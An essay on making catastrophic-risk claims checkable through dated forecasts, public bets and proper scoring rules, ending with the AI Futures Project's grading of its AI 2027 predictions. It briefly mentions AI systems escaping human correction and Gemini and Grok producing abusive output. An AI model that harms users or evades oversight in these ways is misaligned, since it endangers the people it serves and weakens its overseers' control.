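# Dated forecasts, public bets and self-scoring in catastrophic-risk research and funding

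## What makes a claim about catastrophe checkable

A dated forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. Weather forecasters have long made such forecasts, and some people who study global catastrophes have more recently begun to do the same. Global catastrophes are events that could kill a large part of humanity, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of control over artificial intelligence. Some of these researchers also bet on their forecasts in public and later grade them. The aim is to give outsiders a way to check people who ask for money and laws now to prevent disasters that may never come.

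AI-risk researchers study how advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human correction. Their skeptics, many of them economists and computer scientists, think such outcomes are very unlikely or far off. Superforecasters are people who rank among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. Metaculus is a website where volunteers put probabilities on written questions. Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation started in 2002, is a register of public wagers. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of catastrophic-risk work, had its staff attach forecasts to their grants. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

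### From a warning to a forecast

Nobody can show the claim "AI could plausibly cause a disaster soon" to be false. If ten years pass without a disaster, the speaker can reply that "could" never meant "would". If a software fault closes an airport for a day, the speaker can claim to have been right. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) described such vagueness as a survival skill among well-known pundits, who present a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy.

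A checkable claim must first define the event. "Disaster" might mean a market crash, a blackout or a war, and "cause" might cover a criminal who uses AI exactly as its makers intended. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, which they credit to Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is hard to answer definitively because people have no agreed way to tell one type of AI goal from another. The guidelines suggest replacing a big question with several narrow ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?" they suggest asking about the country's rank in the International Monetary Fund's figures for national output, the dollar's place as a reserve currency, and the ratio of public debt to output.

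A checkable claim about an event also needs a threshold. The Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) put one in the title of their question, which asked whether, before 2025, an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for more than $1 billion of damage to infrastructure in a G20 country. Two other Metaculus questions, both about an event before 2032 caused by an AI malfunction, show how much the threshold matters. Forecasters gave 80% when the threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and 40% when it was 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Two people quoting those figures could easily think they disagreed about AI when they were using different thresholds.

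"Soon" has to become a date, which Metaculus asks for in the question text. "Could plausibly" also needs replacing, because people can read very different odds into such phrases. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". The CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He concluded that "possible" should mean only that a thing is neither certain nor impossible. He listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms, so on his reading the warning about AI gives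 no odds.

Ordinary readers are no more consistent in how they interpret words like "possible". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) use as their benchmark a synthesis of 20 studies in which some people placed "possible" near 0% and others near 50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a range of 17% to 89% for the same word. It also cites an older experiment in which people read the same expression as a higher number when the event was common and a lower one when it was rare. Readers therefore probably take a warning about a rare disaster to mean a lower probability than the writer intended, by an amount the writer cannot know. Giving a number avoids this problem and also preserves information that is lost in words. When Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the coarseness of common verbal categories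 in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, accuracy fell.

The last two parts of a checkable claim are the source that will settle it and the judge who will read that source. Metaculus tells question writers to name an authoritative source, check that it will still exist when needed, and give a fallback in case it doesn't. Its own administrators make the final decision. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that at Open Philanthropy the judge was typically the staff member who had made the forecast. This is convenient but leaves room for generous readings.

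With everything in place, the warning might read:

> There is a 10% chance that a malfunctioning AI system will directly cause at least 1,000 deaths in one incident before January 1, 2032. An official inquiry in the country concerned or, failing that, two of three news agencies named in advance must confirm the cause and the death toll. A person with no stake in the answer, also named in advance, will decide whether the forecast came true.

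Everything after the probability is part of the resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. The new claim is duller and much narrower than the old one. For instance, it leaves out criminal misuse, so a speaker mainly worried about that should write a second forecast.

### Publishing, betting and scoring

Publishing a dated forecast fixes the number and the wording before anyone knows the answer. That alone stops the forecaster from later misremembering the claim as bolder or more cautious than it was. A forecaster who is wrong loses only reputation, and often not much of it.

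A bet adds an opponent, who has a reason to look for loopholes in the resolution criteria before signing. On Long Bets, a person posts a prediction covering at least two years, and it becomes a bet when someone challenges it. The Long Now Foundation pays the stakes to a charity that the winner nominates. The odds also give some evidence of what each side believes. If a researcher stakes $1 against a skeptic's $4 that the disaster above will happen, the break-even probability, at which neither side gains on average, is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Accepting the bet suggests that the researcher thinks the probability is above 20% and the skeptic thinks it is below, though people also bet for fun or publicity.

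How much a bet reveals depends on those odds. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* lists even odds among the site's mandatory terms, so a wager there shows only which side of 50% each party is on. This limits its use for catastrophe claims, because someone who puts a disaster at 10% and wants urgent action would be on the same side as someone who puts it at 0.01% and finds the subject silly. Someone who bet on extinction also couldn't collect after winning, so some bettors pay the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he paid Greg Colburn $250 in exchange for $500 plus inflation if the world survives to 2030.

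Scoring a batch of past forecasts tests the forecaster, while publishing and betting deal with one claim at a time. Scoring requires many resolved forecasts, including the embarrassing ones. Open Philanthropy's staff had scored 743 of their forecasts by March 2022.

### Calibration and discrimination

Imagine three people who each forecast the same ten events, five of which then happen.

| Events | Outcome | Ann | Ben | Carl |
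|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | happened | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | did not happen | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 6 | happened | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 7 to 10 | did not happen | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| **Log score** (nearer zero is better) | | −1.00 | −0.72 | −1.34 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ann gave ten events a 50% chance and five happened, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben is too, because four of the five events he gave an 80% chance happened, and so did one of the five he gave a 20% chance. Carl is overconfident, because only four of the five events he gave a 99% chance happened. Overconfidence is the usual fault. Muehlhauser (2016) writes in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that without training, people may be right only 70% of the time when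 they claim 90% confidence, and that a few hours of practice on factual questions can correct much of this overconfidence.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Ann shows none, because she needed only the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen (five in ten in this set). Prieto makes the same point with an imaginary stock market in which half the shares rise each month. An investor who says 50% about every share is perfectly calibrated but makes no money. Ben and Carl sort the events identically, so their discrimination is equal, and they differ only in how extreme their probabilities are.

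Counting right and wrong calls cannot show that difference, because both men were on the correct side of 50% eight times out of ten. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a count cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50%.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Ben was off by 0.2 on eight events, a squared error of 0.04 each, and by 0.8 on two, a squared error of 0.64 each. His score is therefore (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a perfectly wrong one scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

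The log score is the average of log₂ q over the events, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Ben gave 80% to the actual outcome eight times and 20% twice, so his score is (8 × −0.322 + 2 × −2.322)/10 = −0.72. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, reverse the sign and treat the score as a penalty, which doesn't change how forecasters rank.

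With base-2 logarithms, scores are measured in bits. Ben leads Ann by 2.8 bits over the ten events. Two to the power 2.8 is about 7, so Ben's forecasts gave the actual sequence of outcomes about seven times the probability that Ann's did.

Carl beats Ann by the Brier score but is well behind her by the log score, because of his two bad misses. Under the log score, the penalty for giving 1% to something that happens is 6.6 bits, and the penalty for giving it 0% is infinite, whereas the Brier penalty for a single forecast can never exceed 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two scores can keep ranking forecasters differently however much data comes in, so the choice of score has to depend on what the forecasts are for. Someone preparing for disasters has good reason to worry about errors like Carl's. Waghmare and Ziegel also report that, among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier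 score and Metaculus uses the log score.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a worked case. Suppose you believe an event has a 60% chance. If you say 60%, your expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24. If you say 65%, it rises to 0.2425. In general, if you believe p and announce x, your expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and you can't change it. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when x equals p.

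It is easy to write a scoring rule that rewards exaggeration. Predd and colleagues give an example that penalizes the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance of happening faces an expected penalty of 0.48 for saying so, 0.47 for claiming 65%, and 0.40 for claiming 100%. The forecaster therefore does best by turning every mild opinion into a certainty. Proper rules remove the incentive to exaggerate that the score itself creates, but not other incentives, such as a wish to alarm or calm the public.

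### What one outcome shows

A prediction market put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down Obamacare. When the court upheld the law, a *New York Times* journalist called the forecast wrong. Tetlock and Dan Gardner objected in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (Wall Street Journal, 2015) that the market had also given the law a 25% chance of surviving, and that nobody can judge a single probabilistic forecast by whether the likelier outcome happened.

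Suppose a forecaster is either well calibrated or a bluffer whose confident claims come true only half the time. A 75% claim fails with probability 0.50 if the forecaster is a bluffer and 0.25 if they are well calibrated, so a failure doubles the odds that they are a bluffer. A failed 99% claim multiplies those odds by 50. A successful 99% claim, however, only about doubles the odds that the forecaster is well calibrated. A single outcome is therefore strong evidence about a forecaster only when it contradicts a forecast near 0% or 100%.

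Testing the accuracy of probabilities in the middle of the scale takes many forecasts. If someone's 70% claims actually come true 60% of the time, ten of them should yield six successes instead of seven, but luck alone commonly moves the count by one or two. It takes roughly 85 such claims before the gap is twice the typical variation from luck.

Most catastrophe forecasts are near 0% and most of the questions resolve No, so a single result is usually weak evidence about which forecast was better. On dschwarz and will_aldred's question about an AI cyberattack, the Metaculus community's forecast was 0.5%, and the question resolved No in January 2025. A forecaster who had said 5% would have received a Brier score of 0.0025, compared with the community's 0.000025. Both scores are close to perfect, and the outcome favors the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05. It would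 take about 50 independent questions like this one, all resolving No, to bring the factor to ten, and a single Yes would cancel it.

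## Arguments for and against putting numbers and dates on risk

People who want warnings turned into dated forecasts usually give some mix of four reasons. Numbers make clear what the speaker claimed. Dates and resolution criteria make errors visible. Having something at stake discourages people from saying things they don't believe, and a record of hits and misses lets forecasters improve. Each reason depends on a different assumption, and some of these assumptions hold much better than others for forecasts of human extinction.

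### Precision

The argument from precision assumes that a speaker has a fairly definite degree of belief that words fail to convey. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a "fair" chance of success. Friedman and colleagues cite an account in which a General Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures, and considered the misreading of "fair" one of the project's main misunderstandings.

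Numbers also let readers check whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent, without waiting to see if the event happens. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of human extinction from AI this century at one in a million. The skeptic also gives a 1% chance that a malfunctioning AI will kill 1,000 people before 2032, and says that such an accident would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates contradict each other, because the accident scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the skeptic's total. If the skeptic had instead called the extinction risk "negligible" and the accident "unlikely", and said "I'd worry more" after an accident, probably nobody would have noticed the contradiction.

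The same arithmetic applies to people who are worried about the risk. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10%, give the accident even odds of happening before 2032, and expect to raise the estimate to 12% if it does. Other things equal, the researcher must then lower the estimate to 8% if it doesn't. Checks like these work even for extinction, which nobody would survive to confirm. But they only test whether a person's beliefs are consistent, and consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong.

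### Accountability

Forecasters are accountable only if somebody checks their forecasts and the results matter to them. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) that being right matters too little in academic careers. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today, so a good story helps a career more than a claim that proves correct decades later. One of his examples was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930. Geologists began to take the theory seriously in the 1960s.

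Hanson proposed "idea futures", a market in bets on scientific questions. In such a market, Wegener could have offered to bet at 1-to-4 odds that an official body of geologists would vindicate his theory of continental drift within a century, which implies a probability of at least 20%. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to accept that figure or put up money to push it down. Wegener or his children could have sold the bets at a profit as evidence came in, without waiting the full century.

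*Prediction Markets for Science* (Simply Statistics, 2015) argues that only an experiment gives real information about a hypothesis. Few bettors will have run one, so a market mostly collects opinions. Hanson partly answers this objection with an imaginary laboratory that spends $300,000 measuring a particle's mass, quietly buys bets, publishes its result and earns $400,000. The market must be large enough to cover the cost of the research, and in his example a foundation had put in millions.

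Opinions can be informative. *Gambling Can Save Science* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) describes how Camerer and colleagues tried to replicate 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. A market they ran beforehand predicted very well which studies would replicate. The traders knew that an experiment would soon settle their bets, which traders in a market on human extinction could not expect.

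Public accountability can also distort what people say. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, warn that overconfidence and confirmation bias become especially troublesome when people's names are attached to their figures. They describe interviews in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts disputed that this could ever happen. After Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need, only one still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health responses would always be good enough. But the experts refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations. Asking for specifics improved their answers, but they might not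 have answered at all if they had been required to publish under their own names.

### Stakes

In 2012 Nate Silver, whose election model gave Barack Obama odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, offered a critic a bet. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted his blog, called this inappropriate for a Times journalist. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). He argued that a bet costs a bluffer more than an honest speaker, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. Suppose a pundit gives an event a 75% chance and stakes $3 to win $1. A pundit who believes that figure expects to break even on average, while one who privately believes 50% expects to lose $1.

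Tabarrok also suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at his model's odds, pick the side at random, and tell him which side only after the election. This would remove any reason to favor a candidate, but it would also remove the average penalty for a wrong probability. If the forecaster says 75% and the true chance is 50%, one side of the bet loses on average what the other gains, so a side picked at random averages zero. The forecaster would lose money on average only if someone who disagreed with the forecast could choose which side to take.

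A bet also doesn't always show what the bettor believes. In *Bets and Beliefs* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok describes two people who bet against the economist Noah Smith and both thought him an idiot for accepting. Smith had arranged the bets so that he couldn't lose, so they revealed nothing about his views. Tabarrok thinks this is unusual, because most personal bets are hard to offset elsewhere. With bets about AI, a more common problem is probably that people bet to insure themselves. A programmer who fears losing work to AI could sensibly bet on rapid progress while thinking it unlikely.

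That same month, Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger at Marginal Revolution, compared small bets to sports loyalties in a post there. He would look instead at whom people married, how much they spend and how they use their time to find out what they really think. By that standard, a researcher who left a well-paid job to work on AI risk has already placed a large bet. Bryan Caplan replied in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* (Bet On It) that large financial choices depend on too many things at once. Someone may correctly expect unemployment to fall to 4% and still have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect the fall. The researcher's career is just as hard to interpret, since it may also reflect friendships or an interest in the technical problems.

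Cowen had earlier worried that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan conceded in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (Bet On It) that such an obligation might tax thinking out loud, but only when people refuse to back down after constructive criticism. He also holds, in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, that people who refuse to bet know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. This claim is too strong for catastrophes, because someone who made an ordinary bet on extinction and won could never collect, which is reason enough to refuse.

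Cowen's objection to small bets leaves one part of Tabarrok's case standing, which is that even a $10 bet needs precise terms.

### Learning from long-range forecasts

Forecasters can learn from feedback if it arrives while they can still use it, but many catastrophe forecasts run for decades. So Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at forecasts of ten years or more whose end dates had passed. He found a few systematic evaluations of such forecasts and, for Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up to one with an unusually transparent method. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

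Vague wording was one reason forecasts were hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another from that year was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or wide delivery of several. Some forecasters were more precise. One predicted in 1980 that world population would grow 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check against the record.

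Even exact forecasts could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000 at about 232 million. The follow-up study found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

The forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody could test their calibration. There was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, such as extending the past trend, to show whether the questions had been easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies had gone back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

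Philip Tetlock's research avoided most of these faults, but its results came mainly from shorter horizons. His study of expert political judgment included questions running up to 25 years, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published in 2005. Muehlhauser noted in 2023 that further long-range results from that study had since appeared.

The review supports putting numbers and dates on risk in one way, since earlier forecasters would have left a usable record if they had given probabilities and clear criteria. It doesn't support either side on whether people can forecast decades ahead. It also shows that precision can be hard to achieve, as Muehlhauser admitted that most of Open Philanthropy's own forecasting questions were imprecise because the factors that mattered most to a grant were impossible or impractical to state exactly.

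### Three ways to justify a probability of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on openly released AI models, for instance, would burden the people who use them. If the reason for the ban is an extinction probability, someone must be able to explain where that probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do so, and think all three fail.

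Inductive estimates of risk rely on a reference class of similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. Political events are harder to classify. For extinction caused by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, though they accept that the lack of a suitable class is a matter of degree. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) likewise note that some scholars regard every event as unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class.

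Deduction works from a trusted theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and nuclear test data indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

Estimates can differ widely even when they use the same model. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used a simple model in which a worker is infected and containment then fails, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. The US government nevertheless paused funding for some of this research in 2014. If governments may act only on probabilities with an agreed derivation, that pause was unjustified.

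That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Every source on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied on it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the public treats such figures as measurements, because most published probabilities do come from some method. They don't think a good record on other questions makes forecasters' estimates of extinction risk reliable, partly because ordinary scores barely penalize exaggerated estimates of very rare events. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear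 AI are more likely to join the groups that make them.

### What each side needs

Defenders of these forecasts reply that critics make forecasts too, but in words instead of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, speak of policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They came close to giving a number when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a figure near 0.015%.

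A second argument for numerical forecasts is that they can respond usefully to evidence even without a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, while newspaper commentators were contradicting each other. Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. However, those forecasters could watch troops gather, and they had an answer within weeks. People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI often also disagree about which observations would count as warning signs.

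Defenders also argue that people who keep misjudging the pace of AI progress deserve less trust about where it leads. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that correctly forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting more of them. The dispute is over whether that skill extends to forecasting extinction, and Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to find out. A forecaster could be right about every benchmark and still not know whether a very capable system would obey its makers.

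The case for forecasting is therefore strongest for events that might come before a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with its defenders there. Their weakest premise is that only people who want restrictions must justify their probabilities. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this one-sided burden on political grounds, because restrictions take away freedom. Someone who thinks a government also owes its citizens an explanation for letting companies endanger them will reject that defense, and better forecasting methods would not settle the disagreement.

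### False precision and implicit numbers

Someone who gives a figure such as 15% implies that they can tell it apart from 10% or 20%. Good geopolitical forecasters often can. Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse categories discard information, especially from the most accurate forecasters, and her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But most of the forecasts behind those findings ran for one to six months, so they do not show that such small differences in probability carry information about extinction by 2100.

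*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments on how numerical probabilities affect the judgments of national security professionals. Participants given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, contrary to what critics of precision had feared. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly the weaker forecasters.

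A single number can also hide a very wide range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a catastrophe is between one in a million and one in ten, and regards each power of ten in that range as equally likely. The median is about 0.03% and the mean is about 0.9%, nearly thirty times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that proper scoring rules reward reporting the mean, while the median may be closer to what most people mean by a belief. Beard and colleagues recommend the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are. A forecaster could then write "about 1%, with very low confidence" and give the range.

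The usual reply to people who refuse to give a number is that their choices imply one anyway. Suppose a $1 billion program would halve the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Judged by average cost alone, the program is worth funding if the risk is above 0.02%, so a government that declines it seems to be acting as if the risk were lower. But the government may doubt that the program works or object to it on other grounds, so its choice reveals a probability only if everything else in the calculation is agreed. *Probabilities, prioritization and Bayesian mindset* adds that theories of how ideally rational agents behave do not straightforwardly tell real people to assign explicit probabilities.

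### Publishing a probability and acting on it

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers publishing extinction probabilities, but they ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that report only averages. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* is more critical, arguing that a 30% chance of doom is empty because the person who gave it can claim to be right whether AI goes well or badly. The same is true of any single 30% forecast. Hundreds of similar forecasts would expose a bad forecaster, but we don't have them for extinction. Publishing a probability still lets others look for contradictions and see when someone's view changes, even if the number is inaccurate.

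A government considering a law needs to know how much the law would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, as well as how large that risk is. A law that cuts a 10% risk by a twentieth and a law that halves a 1% risk both reduce the risk by half a percentage point. People whose risk estimates differ tenfold might therefore agree about a law, while others with the same estimate might disagree about whether it would work.

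Large disagreements about the probability of extinction matter when officials multiply that probability by the number of deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. If officials also count everyone who might be born, almost any probability above zero can outweigh every other concern. *Democratising Risk* criticizes this use of expected value and warns that it could lead to responses that harm humanity more than they help.

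Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. That guards against overreaction, but such a policy could be far too weak if the risk is 10%. Cosmos Institute suggests funding several approaches, starting with cheap and reversible measures, and setting thresholds for observable harm. A legislature could, for example, decide now that an AI malfunction causing 1,000 deaths would trigger mandatory inspections. Its members would have to agree on the threshold, the source for the death count and who decides whether the threshold has been met, but they wouldn't have to agree on how likely such a malfunction is.

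## How AI-risk researchers have scored their own dated forecasts

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes how AI companies automate their own coding, then their research, and build superintelligence over the course of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a superforecaster. In early 2026 it was too soon to check the predictions about automated research and superintelligence, but the team had also included figures for 2025, such as benchmark scores, revenues and computing power. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expresses the wish that Anthropic had added intermediate predictions of this kind to its forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027.

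### Measuring the pace of progress

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For the numerical predictions, it estimated the pace of actual progress as a multiple of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, where 1 means progress is on pace and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix 500 real software problems, is a simple case. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The actual best score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points. Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain (2.5/13) gives a multiplier of about 0.19. Dividing the scores themselves (74.5/85) would give 88%, which hides the miss because models could already score 72% when the forecast began.

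The result also depends on which scores count. *AI 2027* named a benchmark, a number and a date, but some developers also report higher scores from systems that make several attempts at each problem and submit one of them. An outsider's review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), counted scores of 80% to 82% and concluded that the world was only about a month behind the scenario. A score of 80% would raise the multiplier to 8/13, or about 0.6.

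Progress on coding time horizons was similarly hard to grade. The evaluation organization METR estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest coding tasks that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. This length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph the team first shared, which contained an error.

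The scenario's 15 numerical predictions had a mean multiplier of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them were about computing power, which had mostly grown on pace, so the team averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, and the team reported roughly 65%.

Suppose the figure was 100% for each of the seven computing predictions and 53% for each of the other eight, two in each of four categories. The average of all 15 would be (7 × 100 + 8 × 53)/15, or 75%. Weighting the five categories equally would give (100 + 4 × 53)/5, or 62%.

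The team grouped the forecasts because it is most uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, so forecasts of the computing power itself shouldn't dominate the grade. This seems sensible, and it produced a worse grade. Still, anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the outcomes can move a grade like this by ten or twenty points.

The team converted the grade into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline by 0.65. *AI 2027* has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. The division gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

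### The uplift dispute

The lowest grade, 17%, was for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. An essay on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out the low score and argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, since the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo replied that the grade was harsh. In April 2025 the team had overestimated the current level of uplift, and by its later estimates, uplift at the end of 2025 was about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

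An invented example shows how much the starting estimate matters. Suppose the team believed that AI made researchers 1.2 times as fast at the start of the year and predicted 1.5 times by the end, while the true figures were 1.0 and 1.25. Measured from the mistaken start, the speedup rose by 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.3, or 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the true start, it rose by 0.25, or 83%. Kokotajlo is right that misjudging the starting point and misjudging the pace of change are different kinds of error. But misjudging how useful AI is today also matters for the forecast, so I would not simply remove that error from the grade.

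 Nor can anyone observe uplift directly, so the team graded its forecast against its own best guess.

OpenAI's revenue was ahead of the scenario, at a rate of about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company reached that value. Lifland explained under the Second Thoughts essay that a published grade of 80% for money was the average of the grades for revenue and valuation. Valuation alone scored 44%, which implies about 116% for revenue.

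### Grading sentences

The team also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, though it admitted that some were easy because they were already true in April 2025. Other predictions were wrong. For example, the leading company in the scenario was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team thought the real lead was zero to two months.

*AI 2027* predicted that AI models in real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote limited the prediction to behavior that users did not encourage. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and users had provoked some but not all of its behavior. The team called the incident a potential counterexample and left the question undecided.

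Readers disputed other verdicts. The team graded bioweapon capabilities as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their safety levels for biology. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for the higher level, which is a precaution rather than a finding that the model is dangerous. Another commenter asked what "frequently" meant in a prediction that companies would frequently update their models.

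### Scenarios, most likely years and medians

Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened, while their modal year is the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and less in each later year. The modal year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive in 2027.

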